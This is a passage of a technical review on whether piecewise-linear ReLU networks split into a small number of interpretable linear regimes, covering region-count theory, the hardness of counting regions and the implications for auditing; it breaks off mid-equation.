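# Do neural network behaviours decompose into a small number of interpretable regimes?

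## What linear regions and regimes are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Nobody writes its rules down, but a bank that uses a network to score loan applicants, or a hospital that uses one to plan discharges, may have to show that it behaves properly. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Checking the network would be much easier if it did only a few different things, each on a recognisable kind of input. An auditor could then describe each behaviour, test it separately, and know which test applied to which case.

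Many common networks are piecewise linear, which gives some support to the idea that their behaviours decompose into regimes. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply one linear function in each. There are usually too many regions to inspect one by one, so an auditor needs them to group into a small number of regimes that a person can describe and check. Regulated industries took an early interest. In *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, Knauth (2020) used the linear pieces of networks to build interpretable models during an internship with the model-risk group of the bank Wells Fargo, and cited growing regulatory scrutiny as a motive. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) likewise cite settings that demand auditing, debugging or accountability as the motivation for *REALM*, a method for replacing a network with a set of linear models.

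### Why a fixed activation pattern leaves a linear function

The basic component is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ thus computes $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$ on input $x$. The unit is on when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and off otherwise. A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs, and a deep network feeds each layer's outputs into the next. The last layer usually computes weighted sums without applying a ReLU.

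The switch between on and off is the only source of non-linearity in such a network. A unit that is on multiplies its sum by one, and a unit that is off multiplies it by zero. The activation pattern for a given input is the list of which units are on and off. If the pattern stays fixed, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, write out the result for two hidden layers. Let $W_1, W_2, W_3$ be the weight matrices and $b_1, b_2, b_3$ the biases. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit of the layer that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then for every input with that pattern the network computes $f(x) = Ax + c$, where

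$$A = W_3 M_2 W_2 M_1 W_1,$$

$$c = b_3 + W_3 M_2 b_2 + W_3 M_2 W_2 M_1 b_1.$$

The masks $M_1$ and $M_2$ delete every path through a unit that is off. Each further layer contributes one more mask and one more weight matrix. (Strictly, a linear function plus a constant is "affine", but most of the literature says "linear" for both.)

The matrix $A$ is the network's Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one output per unit change in one input feature, as long as the pattern stays the same. Anyone with access to the weights can recover the exact function that the network applies to a particular loan applicant with a few matrix multiplications, but the next applicant may have a different pattern and a different function.

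This description is exact only for networks with piecewise linear units. Networks with smooth units such as GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, have no sharp regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a softened version of the description might work for them.

### A network with two units

The smallest interesting case is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) codes true as 1 and false as −1, so the output should be positive at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and negative at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No single linear function can do this, because the sum of its values at the first two points always equals the sum at the other two, whereas XOR needs the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative.

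Their network solves the problem with two hidden units, $u = \max(0, x + y + 1)$ and $v = \max(0, x + y)$, and the output $f = 2u - 4v - 1$. Two units allow four on/off patterns:

| $u$ | $v$ | Inputs with this pattern | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x + y > 0$ | $-2x - 2y + 1$ |
| on | off | $-1 < x + y \le 0$ | $2x + 2y + 1$ |
| off | off | $x + y \le -1$ | $-1$ |
| off | on | none | $-4x - 4y - 1$ |

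The functions follow from the masked product. When both units are on, multiplying the output weights (2, −4) by a matrix of ones gives slopes of (−2, −2), and the constant is $-1 + 2 \cdot 1 - 4 \cdot 0 = 1$. Switching $v$ off removes the −4 and leaves slopes of (2, 2).

The three regions are parallel bands across the plane. The output is −3 at (1, 1), −1 at (−1, −1), and 1 at both mixed points, so all four signs are right. The mixed points lie on the border $x + y = 0$, where the formulas on either side agree because the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

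No input can produce the pattern in the last row, because $x + y$ would have to be both above 0 and at most −1. The masked product still yields a function for this pattern, but it doesn't describe the network's behaviour on any input. Sattelberg and colleagues give such unreachable cases as part of the reason a network with $n$ units has fewer than $2^n$ regions in practice. They add that a region can exist and still not matter, because it lies outside the range of the data or is too small to contain any data points.

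### Activation regions and linear regions

Counting activation regions is easy to confuse with counting linear regions, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, complained that the literature often did so. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. It is always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function, and it need not be convex. A network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions. Several activation regions can merge into a single linear region, for instance where a whole layer is off and the state of the earlier units no longer affects the output.

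The two counts agree in the XOR network but differ in a small example from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025), which also identifies six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in common use. The example network has six hidden units in two layers and computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. Seven activation patterns occur, two of them only along a line. Yet the network applies just three functions, $0$, $-x$ and $-y$, each on one connected region, and the region for $-y$ covers more than half the plane. A list of activation patterns would thus contain more than twice as many entries as the network has behaviours, even before allowing for approximation. But Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for most settings of the weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so any large reduction has to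 come from tolerating some error.

### What makes a set of regions a regime

A regime is a set of inputs, possibly made up of many separate regions, on which one simple description of the network's behaviour holds within a stated tolerance. The description is usually a linear function, called the local model. Cheng and colleagues use the word in nearly this sense, for unions of activation regions on which the network is approximately linear. For a decomposition into regimes to help an auditor, the number of regimes, $K$, has to be small, the regimes have to cover most of the inputs that matter, and a person has to be able to read the membership rule, which assigns each input to its regime.

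The tolerance and the coverage belong together. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, a procedure for boiling many local explanations down to a few, define coverage as the share of inputs for which at least one local model comes close enough to the network. For $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, local models $g_1, \dots, g_K$, an error measure $\ell$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, that share is

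$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \, \#\left\{ j : \min_{k} \, \ell\big(g_k(x_j), f(x_j)\big) \le \varepsilon \right\}.$$

One local model covers every input if the tolerance is loose enough, and with enough local models even a tolerance of zero is attainable. A claim that a network "has five regimes" therefore means little without $\varepsilon$ and $C$. Coverage also depends on the collection of inputs. Local models that cover 99% of last year's loan applications may not cover kinds of applicants missing from that data.

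The membership rule is the easiest requirement to overlook, and a simple example shows why it is needed. Take any network whose output lies between 0 and 1, and five "local models" that ignore the input and always answer 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One of the five is always within 0.1 of the network's output. So $K$ is 5, the tolerance is 0.1 and the coverage is 100%, but the auditor has learned nothing. This happens because taking the minimum in the formula means picking the best model after seeing the network's answer. ExplainReduce also assigns each input to the local model with the lowest error. Its local models come from explanations fitted to particular inputs and carry far more information than five constants, but you can't tell that from the coverage figure alone.

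Every activation region has an exact membership rule, with one inequality per hidden unit stating on which side of zero the unit's sum must fall. This rule is readable for two units but too long to read for ten thousand, and a regime made of many regions needs many such rules. Cheng and colleagues look for a shorter rule. They train a separate linear classifier, which they call the explanatory gate, to predict from the input features which regime their method has assigned. The gate scores each regime with a weighted sum of the features and picks the highest, so its weights indicate which features push an input towards one regime and away from another. The gate only approximates the real assignment, so an auditor has to check how often the two agree. Agreement was weaker on a data set of Californian house prices, for which the method used 150 regimes, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this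 to the larger and more fragmented partition. A small $K$ thus leaves fewer local models to check and makes the borders between them easier to describe.

The XOR network meets every criterion. It has three regimes, complete coverage and no error, and the rule is to add the two inputs and check whether the sum is above 0, at or below −1, or in between. But how many behaviours a network has depends partly on what one wants to know about it. An auditor who cares only about the sign of the output needs to know only that it is positive exactly when $x + y$ lies strictly between −½ and ½. These two borders lie inside two different linear regions, not on the boundaries between regions.

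### Many regions with one rule, and one region with no readable rule

The number of linear regions in a network, the number of distinct behaviours it has, and whether a person can say which behaviour applies where are separate matters. For example, a single layer of a thousand ReLU units can approximate the parabola $x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 1 by joining a thousand short straight segments. This network has a thousand linear regions, each with a different slope, but the single rule "square the input" describes all of them with an error of at most 0.00000025.

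For the same network, $K$ depends heavily on the kind of description one accepts. If the local models must be straight lines, the count depends on the tolerance. The best line over an interval of width $h$ misses the parabola by at most $h^2/8$, so a tolerance of 0.01 needs 4 regimes, a tolerance of 0.0001 needs 36, and an exact account needs all 1,000. None of these is the true number of regimes, since a description that allows squares needs only one.

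For the opposite case, suppose a network places every image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, in the same linear region. Then $K$ is 1, the coverage is complete, the error is zero and the membership rule is trivial. But each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the local model has 784 coefficients for each output, and nobody can take in that many numbers and predict from them how the network will treat an unusual 7. The description is not simple enough, and counting regions would not reveal this. Cheng and colleagues address this problem on image data by penalising large coefficients and by making their local models linear in features that a network has learned, instead of in raw pixels. The auditor then has to find out what those features represent.

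### What researchers expect

Researchers disagree about whether the approach can work on networks of realistic size. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the number of regions is well below the ceiling of $2^n$ but still very high even for very small networks, and that finding them all takes a lot of computation. Olah makes a more general objection in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). The volume of an input space grows exponentially with its dimension, so Olah argues that any attempt to understand a network as a function over that space will run out of time. Olah thinks restricting attention to realistic inputs does not help enough, because even realistic photographs vary in a great many ways. For example, almost any object can enter the picture from any side. Programmers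 who reverse engineer software read the code and work out what each variable means, rather than tabulating the program's behaviour for every input. Olah wants to study networks in the same way, by breaking their internal activations into parts that people can understand separately.

If Olah is right, a short list of regimes may be the wrong way to describe even a network that people can understand. Twenty independent yes-or-no features, each easy to explain, combine into more than a million cases. Whether such a network has few regimes depends on whether most of those combinations affect the output.

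Sattelberg and colleagues, by contrast, expect many regions to do nearly the same thing, partly because of experiments in which they clustered the linear functions of trained networks. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, a paper on hospital readmissions, presents an optimistic version of this view. It treats a ReLU network as a collection of linear models on disjoint regions, each of which can be read like an ordinary regression. This is correct for each region individually, but it doesn't reduce the number of regressions.

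Black and colleagues give a reason to expect regions to form groups. Two regions that share a border differ in the state of one unit. Their masked products are therefore identical except for the paths through that unit, and the two functions should be similar unless its weights are unusually large. Groups of neighbouring regions might then share a meaning. Black and colleagues are "not sure" that the gain justifies giving up descriptions that hold everywhere.

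The small examples above show two weaknesses in the argument. First, neighbouring regions can have very different functions. In the XOR network, the second unit has an output weight of −4, and crossing its border changes the slopes from (2, 2) to (−2, −2). Second, small differences between neighbours can add up. In the parabola network, neighbouring slopes differ by only 0.002, but the slope climbs steadily from 0.001 in the first region to 1.999 in the last, and no small set of linear models can approximate that closely. Regions collapse into a few linear regimes only if their functions cluster around a few values, and we can only find out whether they do so in trained networks by measuring them.

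## What has been proved about the number of linear regions

A ReLU network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, and therefore at most $2^N$ linear regions. A network whose weights are all zero has one region. Theorists have spent more than a decade working out where different networks fall between these limits, mainly because they regard the number of regions as a measure of how complicated a function a network can represent. The same results also bound the number of regions an auditor might have to check.

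### One hidden layer

With a single hidden layer, the count is a problem in classical geometry. A unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. In a plane this equation describes a line, in three-dimensional space a plane, and in general a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The activation regions are the pieces into which the units' hyperplanes cut the input space. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, took the count from a theorem that Zaslavsky published in 1975. With $n$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions, the number of pieces is at most

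$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i},$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ hyperplanes out of $n$.

Pascanu and colleagues sketch the proof for lines in a plane. Suppose the plane already contains $m$ lines, and a new line crosses each of them at a different point. The $m$ crossing points divide the new line into $m + 1$ segments, and each segment cuts one existing piece in two. The first line therefore adds one piece to the undivided plane, the second adds two and the third adds three. This makes seven pieces, which matches the formula's $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$. Three units could have eight on/off patterns, so at least one pattern never occurs.

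Lines divide the plane into the maximum number of regions only when they are in general position, with no two parallel and no three meeting at one point. The XOR network has three regions instead of four because its two lines are parallel. But hyperplanes with random weights and biases are in general position with probability one, so a one-layer network initialized this way has the maximum number of activation regions.

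The count depends strongly on the number of inputs. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, it is roughly $n^d/d!$, and when $n$ is no larger than $d$, it is exactly $2^n$. A layer of 100 units has 101 regions with one input and 5,051 with two. With ten inputs, a modest number for a loan application, it has about 19 trillion. With 100 or more inputs, all $2^{100}$ activation patterns occur.

Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Their hyperplanes are not in general position, so Zaslavsky's formula overstates the count. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020) derived the exact maximum for one such layer and showed that the average over random weights equals it. For example, applying three filters that each cover two neighbouring pixels to a row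 of three pixels gives six units. Six units that each receive all three pixels can make 42 regions, but this convolutional layer makes at most 40. The maximum is two lower because the three units at each position all ignore the same pixel, so their three planes never meet in a single point.

These regions are far from independent. The output of a one-layer network is a constant plus one term per unit, so the slopes on any region are the sum of the contributions from the active units. A hundred contributions, each with its own on/off rule, therefore reproduce all 19 trillion linear functions. Pascanu and colleagues observe that the regions of deep networks are similarly related, because they share parameters, and that this restricts a network to functions whose structure it can "compress" into its weights. Listing the hundred contributions describes the network by its parts, as Olah recommends,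 but it doesn't give an auditor a short list of regimes, because with generic weights every region has different slopes.

### How depth multiplies regions

A second layer can do more than add further cuts. Consider the tent function

$$t(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max\left(0, x - \tfrac12\right)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. It needs two ReLU units, and it rises from 0 to 1 at $x = \tfrac12$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Telgarsky studied this function in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) under the name "mirror map". Now feed its output into a second copy of itself. As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, the first tent's output runs through the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tent. As $x$ goes from ½ to 1, the first output runs back from 1 to 0, and the second copy produces another tent. The result has two peaks and four linear pieces.

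Each additional layer doubles the number of pieces, so $L$ layers with $2L$ units in total produce $2^L$ pieces. Twenty layers with 40 units in total produce 1,048,576 pieces. In a one-layer network with one input, each unit can add at most one kink. The twenty-layer sawtooth has $2^{20} - 1$ kinks inside the interval, so a single layer would need at least that many units to reproduce it, as *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) points out.

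The million pieces have only two slopes, $2^{20}$ and $-2^{20}$. The slope is positive where the $L$th binary digit of $x$ is 0 and negative where it is 1. The function also has a one-line description: multiply $x$ by $2^{L-1}$, discard the whole-number part, and apply the tent once. Anyone who accepts this kind of description can say that the network does one thing.

With linear local models, though, the sawtooth is much harder to simplify than the parabola network, whose thousand pieces reduce to four at a tolerance of 0.01. Any three successive turning points of the sawtooth are equally spaced and have heights 0, 1 and 0 (or 1, 0 and 1), so a straight line misses at least one of them by ½ or more. At any tolerance below ½, each local model can therefore cover at most two turning points on an unbroken interval, and the twenty-layer sawtooth would need more than half a million local models.

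Pascanu and colleagues had already proved in 2013 that depth can multiply regions when there are several inputs. For $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers with widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least $d$, they showed that some choice of weights produces at least

$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{d} \right\rfloor\right) \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{i}$$

regions, where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved the bound by raising each factor $\lfloor n_l/d \rfloor$ to the power $d$. Later authors tightened the bounds further. According to *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026), Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam also found the exact maximum for networks with one input, under certain conditions on the widths.

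Montúfar and colleagues explain the multiplication as folding. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of one coordinate, since $|x_1| = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, -x_1)$, and two more can do the same for $x_2$. Together they fold the plane along both axes, which lays the four quadrants on top of each other. Any boundary that later layers draw on the folded plane therefore appears in all four quadrants of the original plane. With two inputs, a single layer of eight units can make up to 37 regions, while two layers of four can make at least 44. With twelve units, a single layer can make up to 79 regions, while three layers of four can make at least 176.

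For two inputs and three layers of 64 units, Montúfar and colleagues' lower bound on the maximum number of regions is about 2.18 billion, compared with at most 18,529 for 192 units in one layer. But these regions are less varied than their number suggests, because the construction behind the bound repeats one pattern. Its first two layers only fold and stretch the plane, dividing it into 1,048,576 equally stretched cells. The last layer then divides every cell into the same 2,081 pieces, apart from reflections. Reflecting a piece can only change the signs of its two slopes, so the 2.18 billion regions share at most $4 \times 2{,}081 = 8{,}324$ pairs of slopes, although the constants still vary from cell to cell. Montúfar and colleagues write of an "intrinsic rigidity" that comes from the replication. The highest guaranteed counts thus belong to very repetitive networks, so these counts are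 weak evidence that networks lack simple descriptions.

It is also doubtful that training ever finds such weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that Telgarsky's result does not show that it will. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), a sawtooth network lost most of its pieces when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to its weights and biases. Lowering the tent can also stop the oscillations from multiplying. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* considers a tent of half the height or less. Its output never exceeds ½, so the next copy uses only its own rising side, and stacking more copies yields a single tent with no new oscillations.

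Montúfar and colleagues proved that a sufficiently small change to the weights never reduces the number of regions. This is consistent with the noise experiment, because "sufficiently small" can mean very small. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) expresses each layer's weights in terms of the position of a triangle's peak. Any such position yields $2^L$ regions in a network of $L$ layers, so training can adjust the peaks without losing regions, though ordinary training does not constrain the weights in this way.

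### Random and trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick therefore asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights are random, as at the start of training. Their argument can be followed along a line through the input space, where a boundary between regions occurs wherever a unit switches on or off. A unit switches each time its weighted sum crosses the switching level. With the usual random weights, the sum changes at a moderate rate and the level could lie anywhere in a fairly wide range, so the sum crosses it only a few times. A unit in a late layer then adds about as many boundaries as one in an early layer, and the units' contributions add up instead of multiplying.

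The theorem makes this precise. Let $z(x)$ be the weighted sum that arrives at a unit, and let $\rho_z$ be the probability density of the threshold that the sum must exceed for the unit to switch on. For a ReLU network with one input, the expected number of boundaries in an interval $I$ is

$$\sum_{z} \int_I \mathbb{E}\big[\, |z'(x)| \; \rho_z(z(x)) \; G_z(x) \,\big] \, dx.$$

The sum runs over all hidden units, and $G_z(x)$ equals 1 if the unit can influence the output at $x$ through later units that are on, and 0 otherwise. A unit produces many boundaries only if the weighted sum of its inputs is steep or if its threshold is likely to lie very close to the values of that weighted sum. The formula requires the weights to have a joint probability density, and the biases to have one given all the other parameters. This excludes, for example, networks whose biases are fixed at zero.

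If the slopes and densities are of ordinary size, the number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units and the length of the line. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) determines the constant of proportionality for networks with one input. As the layers become infinitely wide, the expected number of regions is the number of hidden units plus one, with an error that is small relative to that number. A network with a thousand hidden units is therefore expected to have around a thousand regions, although it could have exponentially many.

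In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to any number of inputs. For a network with $N$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume, in any cube above a certain size, is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!} \;\text{ if } N \ge d, \qquad 2^N \;\text{ if } N \le d.$$

This theorem keeps the two conditions on probability densities and adds two more. The average slopes of every unit's weighted sum, and the averages of the slopes' higher powers, must stay below a fixed limit, and the density of the biases must stay below another. The constant $T$ depends only on these two limits. No two connections may share a weight, so the theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick believe something similar holds for them. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021)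 proves a version for units that output the largest of several weighted sums.

Depth does not appear in this bound, and in some small networks more depth reduces the number of regions. Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, proved that a chain of $n$ layers with one unit each has at most $1 + 2(3/4)^{n-1}$ regions on average, if the weights and biases are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. For ten layers the bound is 1.15, because some unit in the chain is very likely to be off and block the signal. Wang also divided ten units among two to five layers in various ways and drew random weights 5,000 times for each arrangement. The arrangements with fewer layers tended to have more regions.

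These results don't settle how many regions a network has after training. Hanin and Rolnick's second theorem also applies to trained weights that meet its conditions, but they acknowledge that training could push the slopes or the density of the biases past any given limit. They therefore counted regions in fully connected networks as the networks learned to classify MNIST digits. Along lines through the origin and a training image, they found about one region per hidden unit at the start of training. The number fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and never moved far from its starting value.

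Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions on the plane through three training images, within a square around those images. For a network with three layers of 64 units, they expected on the order of $192^2$, or about $4 \times 10^4$, regions and reported finding about that many. The later paper gives a more precise prediction for a whole plane, $N^2/2$, or 18,432 regions for 192 units. This is close to the 18,529 that a single layer of 192 units would produce. In networks of several shapes, the measured counts started near this prediction, dipped slightly, and recovered over 20 passes through the training data. A network restricted to a plane effectively has two inputs, so the folding construction shows that three layers of 64 units could produce at least 2.18 billion regions on the same plane, more than 50,000 times as many as Hanin and Rolnick found. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural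 Networks* (2026) likewise notes that trained networks typically stay below the theoretical bounds.

To test whether the digits were too easy to require more regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task where extra regions should help. The prediction for 96 units is 4,608 regions. The count rose as the network memorised more points, but only by a small factor. When there were too many points, training failed, and the network did not form the extra regions that might have helped. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference. MNIST networks that learned partly scrambled labels also gained slightly more regions than usual, but the increase was far from exponential.

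Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the dip occurs because networks first learn broad patterns and then adjust to individual examples. This would explain why the typical distance from an input to the nearest boundary grows early in training and later shrinks. The distance also indicates how far an exact local model remains valid. Hanin and Rolnick measured average distances between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, which for 192 units means between 0.002 and 0.008 in the units of the input. An auditor who computes the exact linear function for one input can therefore rely on it only for very small changes to that input, unless the functions in neighbouring regions are similar.

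### Why "surprisingly few" is still too many

For the MNIST network with 192 units, the theorem does not improve on the elementary limit. Each image has 784 pixels, so inputs outnumber units and the second case of the bound applies. It allows $2^{192}$ regions per unit of volume, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$. The true number is also very large. Before training, the hyperplanes of the 64 first-layer units are in general position in a space of 784 dimensions, so all $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) of their activation patterns occur. The later layers divide these pieces further. The $4 \times 10^4$ regions on a plane are only the small part of this partition that the plane crosses.

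For larger networks, the theorem improves on the elementary limit, but not by enough to show that the number of regions is small. With 10,000 units, 784 inputs and $T$ equal to 1, the bound is about $10^{1205}$, compared with an elementary limit of about $10^{3010}$. "Few" here means that the count does not grow exponentially with depth, although it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

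Networks with very few inputs have far fewer regions. With two inputs and 192 units, a computer can list the tens of thousands of regions, and an auditor could search the list for patterns. With ten inputs, the same formula gives about $2 \times 10^{16}$ regions. But all these figures count regions across whole volumes of input space, which include vast numbers of images unlike anything a camera or scanner would produce. The 70,000 images in MNIST can lie in at most 70,000 regions, however many the network has.

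### Counting regions is hard

Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, calculating the number of regions in a given network is infeasible in general, even without listing them. Their results depend on which of the six definitions of a region is used. The table lists the definitions and the number of regions each gives for the six-unit network that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$.

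| Definition | What counts as one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, leaving out those that are only a line or a point | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece in the smallest possible division into convex pieces, each with one linear function | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest connected open set with one linear function | 3 |
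| Closed connected region | The same with boundaries included, so that two areas can join along a line | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with the same linear function, connected or not | 3 |

For any network, the counts never increase from one row of the table to the next. The first two depend on how the network is built, and the others only on the function it computes. The last definition is the closest to a regime, since it amounts to a regime with a tolerance of zero. Stargalla and colleagues cite Zanotti's result that a network with $d$ inputs and $K$ different linear functions has at most on the order of $K^{d+1}$ open connected regions, which limits how far apart the counts can be. With two inputs, 40,000 connected regions could therefore involve as few as 34 linear functions, up to a constant factor. But Hanin and Rolnick found that most activation regions lie in different linear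 regions, so such heavy repetition is unlikely to arise by chance.

Small differences between definitions have caused errors. Wang described an algorithm that finds all activation regions and merges those that touch and have the same function. Stargalla and colleagues point out that the algorithm doesn't produce the closed connected regions it was meant to find. With a small adjustment, it counts the open connected ones.

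For networks with one hidden layer, it is easy to check whether there is more than one region. Under the last four definitions, this is done by grouping the units that share a hyperplane and testing whether their kinks cancel. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, a problem with no known efficient method. Zaslavsky's formula needs only a few additions, but it gives the exact count only for hyperplanes in general position. The regions of a one-hidden-layer network with random weights are therefore easy to count. The hard cases are networks whose hyperplanes are not in general position. For example, counting is still hard when all the hyperplanes pass through one point and the weights encode the connections of a graph.

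Stargalla and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region under the last four definitions. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also give an efficient way to decide whether any logical formula can be true, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Wang had already shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than $K$ regions, but the proof required networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs.

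Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Suppose the formula has $n$ yes-or-no variables and consists of conditions that must all hold, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network computes

$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\; T(x) + \tfrac{1}{n+1} - \sum_{i} c_i(x)\Big).$$

Here, at inputs whose entries are all 0 or 1, $c_i$ is 0 if condition $i$ holds and 1 if it fails. The function $T$ is 0 at those inputs and negative elsewhere. If an assignment makes the whole formula true, the output at the corresponding input is $1/(n+1)$, with a small bump around it. At every other 0-1 input, a failed condition pushes the output down to 0, and $T$ does the same away from the 0-1 inputs. The network is therefore zero everywhere if no assignment makes the formula true, and has at least one bump otherwise. Deciding whether the network has a second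 region thus also decides whether the formula has a solution.

This example also shows that testing on random samples can miss a regime. With 100 variables and a single solution, the bump occupies less than one part in $10^{200}$ of the cube of inputs between 0 and 1. An auditor who tested a billion random inputs would almost certainly see only outputs of 0, and would record a single regime with complete coverage. The bump is at most about 0.01 high, so ignoring it could be acceptable under a loose tolerance. But multiplying the network's output by a million would make the error serious without creating any new regions.

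Approximating the number of regions is also hard. For networks with three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues modify the construction so that the network has one region if the formula has no solution and at least $2^n + 1$ regions if the formula has a solution. Any estimate with a guaranteed accuracy better than a factor of $2^n + 1$ would distinguish the two cases, so producing such an estimate is NP-hard. A slightly weaker result, with a nearly exponential factor, holds for two hidden layers. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even for some networks with relatively few regions. It is not known whether the count can be approximated efficiently for networks with a single hidden layer.

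A related problem, deciding whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute exactly the same function, is coNP-complete, which for practical purposes is just as hard. If an auditor replaces a network with a simpler surrogate, no efficient method for proving that the two agree on every input will work in all cases. A surrogate with few units makes the comparison easier only if the original is also small. Exhaustive enumeration is feasible for small networks, because the computation it requires depends mainly on the number of units.

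### What follows for regimes

The number of regions is an upper limit on the number of regimes that linear local models require, but it gives no lower limit once some error is allowed. For example, if a network $g$ has a billion regions and its output stays between 0 and 1 on the inputs of interest, then adding $0.01g$ to a linear function $\ell$ gives a function with exactly as many regions, since neither the scaling nor the addition removes a kink. Yet the single linear function $\ell + 0.005$ matches $\ell + 0.01g$ to within 0.005 on those inputs. By contrast, approximating the sawtooth to any useful tolerance still takes nearly as many unbroken linear pieces as the sawtooth itself has.

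These cases differ in the size of the kinks and the steepness of the function. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and its slope stays between $-M$ and $M$. A constant then describes the network to within $\varepsilon$ on any interval of length $2\varepsilon/M$, so about $M/(2\varepsilon)$ constants are enough for the whole range. If $M$ is 5 and the tolerance is 0.01, that makes 250 regimes with trivial membership rules, whether the network has a hundred units or a million. The number is large for the sawtooth only because its slope reaches $2^L$. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* similarly proposes comparing a network's number of regions with the smallest number needed to approximate the target function within a fixed tolerance.

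This guarantee weakens quickly as inputs are added. With $d$ inputs, the same argument divides the input space into about $\left(M\sqrt{d}/(2\varepsilon)\right)^d$ small cubes, which is roughly $10^{29}$ for ten inputs and the same slope and tolerance. The theorems about region counts do not determine whether a particular network with ten inputs needs five regimes or an enormous number.

The hardness results also need care, because they concern the worst networks anyone could construct. Training on loan records is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a logic puzzle, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster counting methods that work on trained networks. The worst case is more relevant if the auditor doesn't trust the network's supplier. A supplier can deliberately set the weights to hide a second behaviour on a tiny set of inputs, so high coverage in random tests offers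 little protection.

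## How many regions trained networks use

The theorems don't determine how many regions a particular trained network has, so researchers have to count them. Several methods work for small networks or small parts of large ones.

### Methods of counting

The most direct method goes through all activation patterns and checks whether any input produces each one. Each pattern corresponds to a list of linear inequalities on the input, and a computer can use linear programming, a type of optimisation, to test quickly whether any input satisfies them all. But a network with 22 units has 4,194,304 patterns, and one with 100 units has more than $10^{30}$, so practical methods try to skip patterns that cannot occur.

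Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, gave this job to an integer-programming solver, which looks for solutions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable $z$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Let $x$ be the unit's inputs, $h$ its output, and $\bar h$ the output it would have if its weighted sum had the opposite sign. For a large enough constant $M$, the constraints

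$$w \cdot x + b = h - \bar h, \qquad 0 \le h \le Mz, \qquad 0 \le \bar h \le M(1 - z)$$

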